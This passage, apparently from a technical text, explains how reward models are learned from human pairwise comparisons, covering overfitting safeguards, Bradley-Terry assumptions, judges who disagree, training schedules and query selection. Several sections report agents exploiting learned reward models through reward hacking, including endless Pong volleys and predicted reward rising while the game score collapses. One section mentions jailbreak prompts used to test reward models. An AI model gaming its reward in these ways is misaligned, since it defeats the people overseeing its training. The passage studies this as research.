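Clip length also affects how well the program can assign credit. A shorter clip narrows down the decisive moment, but a judge needs time to understand what is happening. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. On the robot tasks, they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results with single frames. They chose roughly the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to length, because with shorter clips judges spent most of their time working out what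 was happening.

The sizes of rewards are harder to recover than their order. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a comparison gives the same result whether a reward of 10 is set against 11 or 100. To learn that 100 is much larger, the model needs comparisons that involve the values in between. In the submarine game Seaquest, the comparisons failed to show how much larger the reward is for bringing a full load of divers to the surface than for shooting enemies.

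### Avoiding overfitting

For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues had only about 5,500 human answers. The reward model takes in 28,224 pixel values per step and has more than 14,000 adjustable weights in its image filters alone. With so many weights and so few answers, a network can memorise the answers it was trained on and still predict new ones badly, a problem called *overfitting*. Several safeguards reduce this risk.

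Christiano and colleagues fitted an *ensemble* of three networks instead of one, each to its own random sample of the comparisons. The samples were drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appear several times in a sample and others not at all. The networks should agree where the data determine the reward and tend to differ where each has fitted chance features of its own sample, so averaging their outputs cancels part of the error. The program rescales each network's output before averaging so that none dominates because its numbers are larger. The researchers also used disagreement among the networks to choose which clips to show the judge.

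Each network also has a *validation set*, a 1/e share (about 37 percent) of the comparisons that is kept out of its training. A much higher loss on this set than on the training data suggests that the network is memorising. To counter this, the program uses *regularisation*, here a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. It adjusts the penalty to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss, strengthening it when the ratio is too high and weakening it when the ratio is too low so that the network can fit the data more closely. In some tasks the researchers also used *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one part.

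Ibarz and colleagues used a single network instead of an ensemble. They kept the regularisation and dropout, and added random noise to the images and a penalty on large predicted rewards. In their experiments, choosing questions by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random, and it slowed down the updates. Their reward models still fitted the data well in most games, which suggests that an ensemble may help but is not essential.

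Finally, the program normalises the predicted rewards. Comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point or scale, and reinforcement learning is sensitive to scale. Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards to a mean of zero and scaled them to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. The arbitrary zero point mattered little because the researchers had already stopped robots from ending an episode by falling over, and had hidden the loss of a life or the end of a game from the Atari agents. They did this because such endings reveal information about the task, but it also meant that agents could gain nothing by ending an episode early or prolonging it.

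Much of this recipe is still in use. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on software-writing agents, describes fitting a Bradley-Terry score to each of several attempts at the same task. It uses a squared penalty like the one above and re-centres the scores after every iteration. Without the penalty, an attempt that won all its comparisons would have no finite best score, because raising its score would always improve the fit.

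### How many comparisons

Christiano and colleagues used synthetic feedback to test whether comparisons would still be useful if people could score clips reliably. They fitted one reward model to comparisons and another to the clips' true total rewards. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the totals were hard to predict. On Atari, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better.

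*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) mathematically analyses the choice between training on scores and training on the differences between them, for cases where a program already has the scores. If a rater marks every answer to a hard question two points lower, subtracting one answer's score from another's removes that offset. But when such offsets are small, using differences can make the estimate noisier, so neither approach is always better.

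In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model is then ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two options' features (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

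The error can fall even more slowly with neural networks. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained small networks on synthetic comparisons that followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The true reward lay between −1 and 1. The typical error was 0.242 with 128 comparisons, 0.191 with 2,048 and 0.098 with 131,072. About a thousand times as much data reduced the error by a factor of 2.5, compared with the factor of 32 expected from the 1/√n rule.

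Luo and colleagues derive a guarantee for deep networks. It limits the *regret*, which is the reward lost by taking the option the model rates highest instead of the one that is truly best. With n comparisons, the limit shrinks in proportion to

n^(−s / ((d + 2s)(3 − 2c)))

where d is the number of input dimensions, s measures how smooth the true reward function is, and c, between 0 and 1, measures how clearly judges prefer the best option to the others. With d = 10 and s = 5, halving the limit takes about 4,000 times as many comparisons when c is close to 0, but only 16 times as many when c is close to 1. These are worst-case figures, and real reward models may do much better. The reason clarity helps is simple, though. If the best option is far ahead, even a rough estimate will identify it.

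### Which pairs are informative

Pairs also differ in how much they teach. Liu and colleagues measure this with the *Fisher information*, which indicates how sharply an answer narrows down the weights. For a reward with a single weight, it is

P × (1 − P) × D²

where D is the difference between the two options in the feature that the weight multiplies. The first part is largest when the judge could go either way, and the last part is largest when the options are very different. The two pull against each other, as a calculation with a true weight of 1 shows.

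| Difference in the feature (D) | Probability that the judge prefers the better option | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 |
| 2.4 | 0.917 | 0.439 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.166 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.005 |

A pair is most informative when the judge picks the better option about 92 percent of the time. Pairs that are nearly identical or have an obvious winner give almost no information. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the number of answers needed to tell which of two options is better grows with the inverse square of the gap between them. A gap one tenth the size therefore takes about a hundred times as many answers.

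The reward model's accuracy also depends on how the comparisons link the options. If two chess leagues never play each other, their ratings can't be compared, however many games each league plays. Pukdee and colleagues call this property of a set of comparisons its *connectivity*. It is low if two reward functions can make nearly the same predictions for the pairs in the data and still disagree about the options that matter. The reward model ranks two options correctly as long as its error in estimating the difference between their rewards is smaller than the true difference, or *margin*. A large margin leaves more room for error, and good connectivity reduces the error. In their simulations, choosing the losing option so that pairs were very easy or very hard lowered connectivity. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

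They also tested the idea on four public sets of human and AI preferences between language model answers, training one reward model on 10,000 pairs from each set. They tested all four models on general instruction-following questions from one of the sets, UltraFeedback. The two sets that focused on safety had low connectivity to these questions, and the models trained on them ranked 74 to 75 percent of test pairs correctly. The model trained on SHP, which had the highest connectivity but smaller margins, reached 78 percent, and the one trained on UltraFeedback itself reached 82 percent. The four sets differ in many other ways, so these results can't establish the cause, and the correct answers for the test came from another reward model. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) applies the same two measures to a common way of building such data, in which the best of several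 sampled answers becomes the winner of a pair.

Choosing pairs well can save some of the judge's time. With eight attempts at a task there are 28 possible pairs, and the method in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* compares at most 20 of them, in rounds modelled on a Swiss chess tournament. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes asking the questions that help most in identifying a good policy, since a reward model doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. For example, finding out which of two very bad behaviours is worse would improve the reward model, but the agent should avoid both.

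## What the preference model assumes about the judge

With enough well-chosen comparisons, a reward model can become good at predicting a judge's answers. Whether it also represents what the judge wants depends on four assumptions:

1. The comparisons determine the reward.
2. A judge prefers the clip whose steps add up to more reward.
3. A judge's mistakes are random.
4. All the answers come from one judge, or from judges who want the same thing.

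None of these is strictly true, but some failures do much more harm than others.

### Rewards that comparisons cannot tell apart

Suppose an agent has to reach a goal, and the true reward is −1 for every step until it arrives. A route of 5 steps earns −5 and one of 20 steps earns −20, so the best policy is to take the shortest route. Comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the reward's zero point, so the fitted reward could just as well be 2 higher at every step. The agent would then earn +1 per step, and the best policy would be to never arrive.

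In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) show that adding a constant to the reward can do harm in any task where episodes vary in length. It does no harm if every episode lasts equally long. In their grid-world experiments, the learned behaviour was catastrophically poor unless they corrected for the constant.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what would stay undetermined about the reward function even with unlimited comparisons. It assumes that the judge's answers follow the preference model exactly.

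| What the judge compares | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Pieces of behaviour of any length | the rewards of steps that cannot occur in the environment |
| Whole trajectories from the start | the rewards of steps the agent cannot reach, and shaping terms that leave the best policy unchanged |
| Pieces of any length, with a judge who never makes mistakes | the rewards of impossible steps, and the scale of the rewards, in some tasks along with their relative sizes |

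Allowing clips of any length removes the problem with the constant, because comparing a single step with an empty clip shows whether the step's reward is above zero. In practice, however, a person can hardly judge an empty clip.

A judge who makes mistakes reveals more than one who doesn't, as an example adapted from Knox and colleagues shows. A safe action earns a reward of 0, and a risky action is equally likely to lead to a win or a loss. The loss has a reward of -1, so the risk is worth taking if the win is worth more than 1. A judge who never errs prefers the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, whether the win is worth 1.1 or 0.9. A judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model prefers the safe outcome to the loss 73.1 percent of the time, and prefers the win to the safe outcome 75.0 percent of the time if the win is worth 1.1 and 71.1 percent if it is worth 0.9. Comparing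 these rates shows whether the agent should take the risk.

This extra information all comes from the assumed pattern of mistakes, and Skalse and colleagues stress that their results rely heavily on its exact form. If real judges' mistakes become rarer at a different rate as the gap grows, the fitted rewards may have the right order but the wrong sizes, and an agent needs the correct sizes to weigh risks.

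Comparisons don't determine the reward for steps that are impossible in the training environment, and this matters when an agent moves to a new one. If a robot trained in simulation meets situations that the simulation ruled out, the reward there depends on how the network extrapolates.

### What a clip pays and where it leads

Knox and colleagues compare two clips, one in which a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so a judge who adds up the visible reward prefers the first. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would choose the second.

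They propose that judges compare clips by *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. In a task without chance events, it is

regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

Here R is the clip's total reward, and V is the most reward the agent could collect from a given position. The judge then prefers the first clip with probability 1 / (1 + exp(regret_1 − regret_2)).

A delivery van receives a reward of −1 for every step and is five steps from its destination, so V(start) is −5. In one clip it drives two steps closer, and in another it drives two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so under the summed-reward model the judge is equally likely to choose either. But V(end) is −3 in the first clip and −7 in the second, so their regrets are 0 and 4. Under the regret model, the judge prefers the first clip 98 percent of the time.

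Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited online, who learned a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost a small amount that depended on the road. Participants practised driving and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers removed people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

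Where the difference in summed reward was the same, people still tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position more. The regret model fit better than the summed-reward model, but neither fit closely. On answers held out from fitting, the average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The regret model assigned the participants' answers a probability of about 57 percent on average, and the summed-reward model about 54 percent.

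With roughly 20 to 90 answers, reward functions fitted with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted with the summed-reward model. With 180 or more, reward functions fitted with either model always did. However, the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model, and without them it did worse than driving at random.

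The summed-reward model can succeed even if judges use regret. Rearranging the formula gives

−regret = R + V(end) − V(start)

which is the clip's reward plus a shaping term of the kind that leaves the best policy unchanged. A flexible enough network could therefore fit such answers as sums of step rewards and still lead to the right behaviour, as long as the designer fixes the zero point. The network would have to learn where each step leads as well as what it pays.

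The regret model also requires more of the judge, who has to recognise good play. Knox and colleagues expect judges without expertise to fail at this more often, and they made the delivery game hard enough that participants could not always find the best route. The regret model is also harder to use, because V depends on the reward function the program is trying to learn. Knox and colleagues had to approximate V, using a reward function that was a weighted sum of known features.

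The instructions people receive may influence which model fits their judgements. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only the events they saw, which pushes people towards summed reward. Knox and colleagues suspect that training or interface design can lead people to judge either the quality of a decision or its outcome. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win is a bad decision with a good outcome, so a designer who wants people to judge one or the other may have to tell them which.

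### Separating values from biases

Random mistakes average out as answers accumulate, but systematic ones do not. If judges consistently overlook a certain fault, more comparisons will train the reward model more firmly to ignore it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observed behaviour can separate a person's values from their biases. They split behaviour into two parts. A reward function describes what the person wants, and a *planner* turns those wants into actions, with all the person's skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the result. At least three explanations fit any behaviour whatsoever:

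- The person wants nothing, and their planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants the exact opposite, and always chooses the worst action.

Watching the person in more situations doesn't rule these out, because each explanation can be extended to whatever the person does next.

The usual way to choose among explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the three above need very little beyond that. A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour would also have to specify how strongly each bias acts. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected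 how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Such details make the explanation longer, so a preference for simplicity counts against it.

They argue for this last step informally and call it a conjecture. But the problem of opposites doesn't depend on that step. Reversing both the reward function and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original.

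The argument applies to any behaviour, including answering comparisons. With the reliability parameter β included, the Bradley-Terry probability depends on β × (R_1 − R_2), so changing the sign of both β and every reward leaves the predictions the same. A judge who wants good backflips and usually picks them gives the same answers as one who wants bad backflips and usually picks wrongly. The program avoids the second interpretation only because its designer assumed that β is positive.

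That assumption is hardly controversial, and Armstrong and Mindermann think that building a few like it into the program might be enough for it to learn the rest from data. They point out that people routinely infer what others want and where they are being irrational, and often agree about it, so people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They argue that assuming purely random mistakes is too strong and assuming only simplicity is too weak, but that many possible assumptions fall between the two.

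The delivery experiment shows one way to use that room. Because the participants had learned what each event was worth, the researchers could measure how their answers depended on the reward. This method requires a task with a known reward and participants who accept that reward as their goal. It doesn't show whether people judge the same way when nobody knows the reward.

Without such a check, a pattern in the answers is hard to interpret. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) studied a public set of comparisons between chatbot answers, released by the AI company Anthropic. They gave reward models four extra facts about each answer, including its length and whether it was a refusal. The models' scores for telling preferred answers from rejected ones rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The improvement shows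 that these facts help predict people's choices, but not whether a judge who chose a longer answer wanted more detail or mistook length for quality.

### Many judges, one reward function

Suppose 60 percent of judges rank three options A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. Nobody makes mistakes, and each pair comes up equally often.

| Option | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
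|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most judges prefer A to either alternative. But fitting one Bradley-Terry model to all the answers, with A's reward set at 0, gives B a reward of about 0.31 and C about −1.24. The fitted model predicts that 58 percent of judges prefer B to A, when only 40 percent do, so an agent trained on it will choose B.

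Training raises an option's reward when the option wins more often in the data than the model predicts, and lowers it when the option wins less often. The rewards stop changing once the predicted and actual win rates match for every option. If every pair of options is compared equally often, the option with the highest average win rate therefore gets the highest reward. This is equivalent to the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for each rival a voter ranks below it.

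*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for any *hidden context*, meaning anything that influences the answers but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the judge's identity, the criterion the judge was asked to apply, and a passing mood. The proof assumes evenly sampled pairs and unlimited data.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats preference learning as an implicit election and points out that the Borda count can pass over a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other one head-to-head, as A does in the example. The result also depends on which options are included. Without C, which everyone ranks below B, A would have received the higher reward. This matters because, as the paper notes (citing Dai and Fleisig, 2024), an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language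 model can produce a vast range of answers and changes as the data come in.

The Borda count also gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 percent claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40 percent and C's would rise to 50, leaving A on top with 60.

B could still be the better choice, since no judge likes it least, while 40 percent like A least. Whether it is better depends on how much each group cares, which comparisons don't show. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose these users are 80 percent of the total, and that including the information lowers the value of the answer by 1 unit for each of them and raises it by 10 for each of the others. On average, including it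 is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2. But the answer without it wins 80 percent of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score that answer higher.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if there is hidden context, no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. They also show that the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context shifts the value of every option by independent random amounts drawn from the same well-behaved distribution. Ordinary noise may meet this condition, but the grant doesn't, because it matters far more to some users than the other content does.

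Their remedy, *distributional preference learning*, fits a range of possible rewards to each option. In one version the reward model outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s, and the probability that a judge prefers option 1 is

Φ((m_1 − m_2) / √(s_1² + s_2²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large s indicates that judges disagree about an option, or judge it by different standards.

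The researchers tested this on the Anthropic comparisons. In half of these, judges chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half, the less harmful one. A standard reward model is trained on all the comparisons without information about which criterion applied. The researchers then gave the models *jailbreak* prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model rated the harmful answer above a safe one.

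| Reward model | Trained on | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average reward | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, low end of the range | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model did worse than the standard one when the researchers scored answers by their average reward. It outperformed the standard model when they scored each answer by the first percentile of its predicted rewards, which penalises answers that are good by one standard and bad by another. They tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot on them.

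This caution works well for harmful answers, but it would still leave out the grant information, because the low end of that information's range is the majority's mild annoyance. The method could flag the information as an item on which users differ, and a person would then have to decide what to do. Siththaranjan and colleagues also recommend this kind of inspection.

Another approach is to fit separate reward models for groups or individuals, which Oprea and Bâra list among current responses to disagreement. In the three-option example, one model would favour A and the other B. That solves the problem for a chatbot that can answer each user differently, but if one policy has to serve everybody, someone still has to choose a rule for combining the models.

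### Attention that varies between comparisons

A single judge can produce the same kind of reversal as a divided group. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* starts from the idea that people spend limited effort on each comparison and notice some differences more easily than others. The logarithm of the odds that the judge prefers the first option is

η + β × (R_1 − R_2)

where R_1 and R_2 are the rewards the judge would assign after careful thought. The attention β can now differ from pair to pair, and η is a pull towards one option because of its position, format or familiarity.

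A nearly even split of answers can occur because the two options are close in reward or because an important difference between them is hard to see. With β = 1 and a reward difference of 0.2, 55 percent of answers favour the better option. The share is also 55 percent with β = 0.05 and a difference of 4. A Bradley-Terry model treats the options as close in both cases.

If attention were the same for every pair, it would only rescale the rewards. When it varies between pairs, it can change their order. Suppose A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and C's faults are obvious next to B but easy to miss next to A. Judges prefer A to B 60 percent of the time, A to C 60 percent, and B to C 88 percent. The majority is right about every pair. But if each pair is compared equally often, B wins 64 percent of its comparisons and A only 60 percent, so the fitted model ranks B first.

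Neither more answers nor a larger network would correct this, because for any set of rewards, some combination of attention and pulls reproduces the observed answers exactly. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applied to pairwise comparisons.

The data can at least show when no single set of rewards fits. If one did, the log-odds would add up to zero around any loop of options. In the example, going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* applies this test to 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two language models. Loops accounted for 4.2 percent of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5 percent in simulations that generated votes from a single score per model (p = 0.008). The misfit is small, and counting ties as half a win for each side weakens the evidence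 (p = 0.06). Differences between voters or between their questions could also have caused it.

One proposal is to record how long judges take. In an experiment with 25 people and 31,854 choices, participants picked which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference in closeness was largest. Response time gave a little information about the size of that difference, and a single choice gave almost none. Annotation platforms typically record these times already, so using them would take little extra work. But the bars were in plain view, with no equivalent of a hidden flaw. A judge who never notices a subtle error in a fluent answer might choose quickly, and the short response time would wrongly suggest a clear difference between the answers.

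## Why the questions are spread over training

A judge's answers are evidence only about the kinds of behaviour the judge has seen. An untrained agent behaves very differently from a half-trained one, so answers collected at the start provide little evidence about the agent's later behaviour. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked for comparisons throughout training.

### The training loop

The 2017 algorithm consists of three processes that run at the same time:

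1. The agent acts in the environment and trains on the rewards that the reward model predicts.
2. A program cuts pairs of clips from the agent's trajectories and sends them to a person to compare.
3. Another program refits the reward model to the person's answers and passes the new version to the agent.

Collecting feedback, training the reward model and training the agent all run at the same time. While a contractor watches clips, the agent keeps playing, using the current version of the reward model.

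Suppose an agent playing BeamRider has learned to shoot at enemy ships but rarely avoids their fire. The program cuts 100 pairs of 25-step clips from its recent games and picks 10 to show a contractor, who takes 3 to 5 seconds to judge each pair. In several pairs, one clip shows the agent's ship getting hit, and the contractor chooses the other. The program adds the ten answers to its data and refits the reward model, which now gives a lower reward to steps where the ship is hit. Training on these rewards, the agent begins to dodge. Its next games contain fewer hits, so the contractor has to judge other differences in the next batch, such as whether an agent that dodges well is better than one that shoots more.

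A changing reward function makes learning harder, because the agent may have learned behavior that the new version no longer rewards. Christiano and colleagues chose learning algorithms that work relatively well despite such changes. For the robots, they also adjusted a bonus for unpredictable actions so that the agent would keep trying new things. On Atari, they fitted the reward model to only the latest 3,000 comparisons to give new answers enough weight.

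### More questions at the start

The agent needs some reward to learn from before it can do anything worth judging. Christiano and colleagues therefore began with clips from an untrained policy, which acts more or less at random. These clips supplied a quarter of all comparisons for the robots and 500 comparisons for each Atari game. On Atari, they also trained the reward model on these comparisons before the agent started learning, because the agent might otherwise have learned a bad policy from a meaningless reward and never recovered.

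After this first batch, the rate of questions falls in proportion to

c / (T + c)

where T is the number of steps so far and c is a constant, set to 2 million for the robots and 5 million for Atari. Ibarz and colleagues used the Atari version of this schedule to spread 6,300 comparisons over 50 million steps, after an initial 500. The formula gives roughly the following figures:

| Steps so far | Comparisons per 100,000 steps | Comparisons so far |
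|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 500 |
| 5 million | 26 | 2,300 |
| 15 million | 13 | 4,100 |
| 50 million | 5 | 6,800 |

About 60 percent of the questions fall in the first 30 percent of training. This gives the agent a usable reward function early and leaves enough questions to update it when the agent reaches new situations.

Human judges followed the schedule only loosely. On most Atari games, human answers worked about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that uneven labelling may be one reason they sometimes did worse. If a contractor answers many questions in one sitting, the answers cover only what the agent was doing at the time. Christiano and colleagues also attribute the irregular progress of one robot, the Hopper, to a contractor who departed from the usual schedule.

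### What early answers leave out

The reward model has to extrapolate to behavior that the comparisons don't cover, and its predictions there may be far too high or too low. The agent seeks high predicted reward, so it tends to find behavior for which the prediction is too high. When feedback is collected throughout training, clips of this behavior reach the judge once the agent does it often, and the judge's answers lower the predicted reward.

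Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. They used synthetic labels, which contained no mistakes, but the agents still performed poorly. In Pong, where a player scores by getting the ball past the opponent's paddle, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. This led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

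Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. Early clips may have contained many lost points and few won ones, since a player who moves at random rarely scores. Suppose the model gives −1 for losing a point and 0 for winning one. An endless volley then earns 0, the same as winning every point. Prolonging a volley is also safer than winning it, because winning starts a new volley that the agent might lose.

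In a different test, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from their most successful run on each of nine Atari games, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent had a fully trained reward model from the first step, but it did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with online feedback. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed.

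Ibarz and colleagues suggest that part of the problem was timing. A reward model can predict a clip's total reward fairly well and still assign the reward to slightly the wrong moment. If the model rewards the agent just before it picks up an object, for example, the agent could repeatedly approach the object and back away. This would be a positive reward cycle like the one in CoastRunners.

The agents with online feedback sometimes exploited the reward model too. Their scores dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes, but the exploitation persisted only when the reward model was frozen. Ibarz and colleagues conclude that keeping a human in the training loop is effective at preventing this kind of exploitation in Atari games.

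The claim applies only to Atari, and even there the evidence comes from a test with synthetic labels, in which no exploit could fool the judge. An exploit also has to be common enough to appear in the clips. At the end of the schedule, the judge sees about 250 of every 100,000 steps, so an exploit used once every 10,000 steps would appear in the clips about once every 4 million steps.

The frozen models also show that an agent can succeed without a good reward function. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, examined this in more detail with synthetic labels. They trained a simulated running robot, the HalfCheetah, with online feedback, then froze the reward model and trained new robots on it. They varied how long the original robot trained between rounds of questions, but kept the number of comparisons the same. When the original robot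 trained longer between rounds, it ran better, but the new robots did worse.

The likely reason is that when a robot improves quickly between rounds, it supplies mostly clips of good running. The reward model then has little evidence about the clumsy behaviour that every new robot starts with. McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and they saw no similar trend in small grid worlds.

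One of these grid worlds had two rooms, and the agent earned its reward by staying in the inner room. The original agents rarely went to the outer room, and a reward model with a single network sometimes gave squares there a high reward by accident. Some new agents went to those squares and earned almost nothing. Averaging five networks evened out these peaks, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original.

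Early answers remain useful if anyone wants to train another agent on the same reward model. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues kept only the latest 3,000 of about 5,500 comparisons, so they had dropped about 2,500 of the earliest by the end. But keeping the early answers is not enough. Ibarz and colleagues kept every answer, and three of their frozen reward models still failed.

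### Reusing old experience

Christiano and colleagues used learning algorithms that train on fresh experience and then discard it. This suits a changing reward function, because the rewards always come from a recent version of that function, but it requires a lot of experience. *Off-policy* algorithms need less, because they store past steps in a memory called a *replay buffer* and train on them repeatedly. But when the reward function is still being learned, the stored rewards go out of date.

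Suppose an early reward model gives 0.8 to a step in which a robot throws itself forward, because the robot is moving fast. After training on more comparisons, the model has learned to penalize falling and gives the same step −0.5. An agent that trains on the stored 0.8 will keep learning to throw itself forward.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solves this by recalculating the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes. A few new answers can then correct the rewards for all of the agent's past experience, without anybody having to watch it again. Ibarz and colleagues had already done something similar, storing steps without rewards and calculating the reward each time the agent trained on a step.

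PEBBLE also changes how training begins. An untrained robot mostly twitches, and clips of twitching are hard to compare and not very informative. The robot therefore spends its first 10,000 steps exploring, before anyone answers a question. During this phase, its reward for reaching a state s is

log(distance from s to its k-th nearest neighbour)

where the neighbours are the other states in the replay buffer. The reward is high when the robot does something unlike what it has done before, so the judge's first clips show a wider range of behaviour.

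The number of comparisons varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Judge | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Running or walking with three simulated robots | program | 400 to 1,400 |
| Six robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer | program | 2,500 to 50,000 |
| Swinging a pole on a cart | researchers | 50 |
| Backflip with the Hopper | researchers | 50 |
| Waving a leg with a four-legged robot | researchers | 200 |
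| Walking on both legs instead of one | researchers | 200 |

With 1,400 comparisons, the three running and walking robots did as well as robots trained on the true reward with the same learning algorithm. When Lee and colleagues rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer learning algorithm, it did worse than that algorithm did with the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons.

The backflip took 50 comparisons, compared with 900 in 2017. This suggests that far fewer comparisons are needed, but nobody measured whether the two backflips were equally good, and in both cases the researchers gave the feedback themselves. The robot-arm tasks show that the method can still require a lot of human time. At 3 to 5 seconds each, 50,000 comparisons would take a person 42 to 69 hours.

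On the four-legged robot, recalculating the rewards improved the results significantly, and the exploration phase improved them further. Exploration also helped the rebuilt 2017 method on two of the three robots, so its benefit doesn't depend on the replay buffer.

### Which clips to show

Another way to save the judge's time is to ask better questions. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and had each of the three networks in their reward model predict the judge's answer. They then showed the judge the pairs on which the predictions varied most. The table compares this rule with two others, using made-up predictions for three pairs.

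| Pair | Predicted probability that the first clip wins | Variance of the predictions | Uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical clips | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Networks disagree | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.107 | 1 | 0.35 |
| First clip is clearly better | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |

The uncertainty about the answer is the *entropy* of the average prediction, which is highest when the average is 0.5. Selecting pairs by entropy doesn't distinguish the first two, even though the answer to the first would be a coin toss. The expected information, or *mutual information*, is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. It measures how much an answer would help to decide between the three networks, taken as equally likely hypotheses about what the judge wants.

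In practice, disagreement has worked less well than the table suggests. Christiano and colleagues call their rule a crude approximation and found that it made results worse in some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found it no better than random choice. Lee and colleagues had more success with disagreement and with entropy. Both beat random choice on the four-legged robot and generally did better on the harder robot-arm tasks, but made little difference on the easier ones.

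The weakness of all these rules is that they aim at an accurate reward model rather than a better agent. Ideally, a program would choose the question whose answer is expected to improve the agent most. Lee and colleagues call this intractable, because the program would have to work out how the agent would behave after each possible answer.

Robotics researchers often simplify the problem by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. A program can then keep a probability distribution over the weights and update it after each answer. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021) describes a software library of such methods. One of them, *volume removal*, looks for questions to which each answer is equally likely. It often presents two very similar trajectories, like the nearly identical clips in the table. Choosing questions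 by mutual information avoids this and produces questions that are easier for people to answer.

The person has to wait while the program computes the best question. Asking questions in batches shortens the wait, but the most informative questions may be almost the same, so that the first answer makes the rest redundant. Bıyık and colleagues describe one solution, which starts with a larger set of good questions and repeatedly removes the less informative of the two most similar ones until the batch is the right size. Batches still require more questions in total, because the program can't use one answer to choose the next question in the same batch.

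### Feedback efficiency in 2025 and 2026

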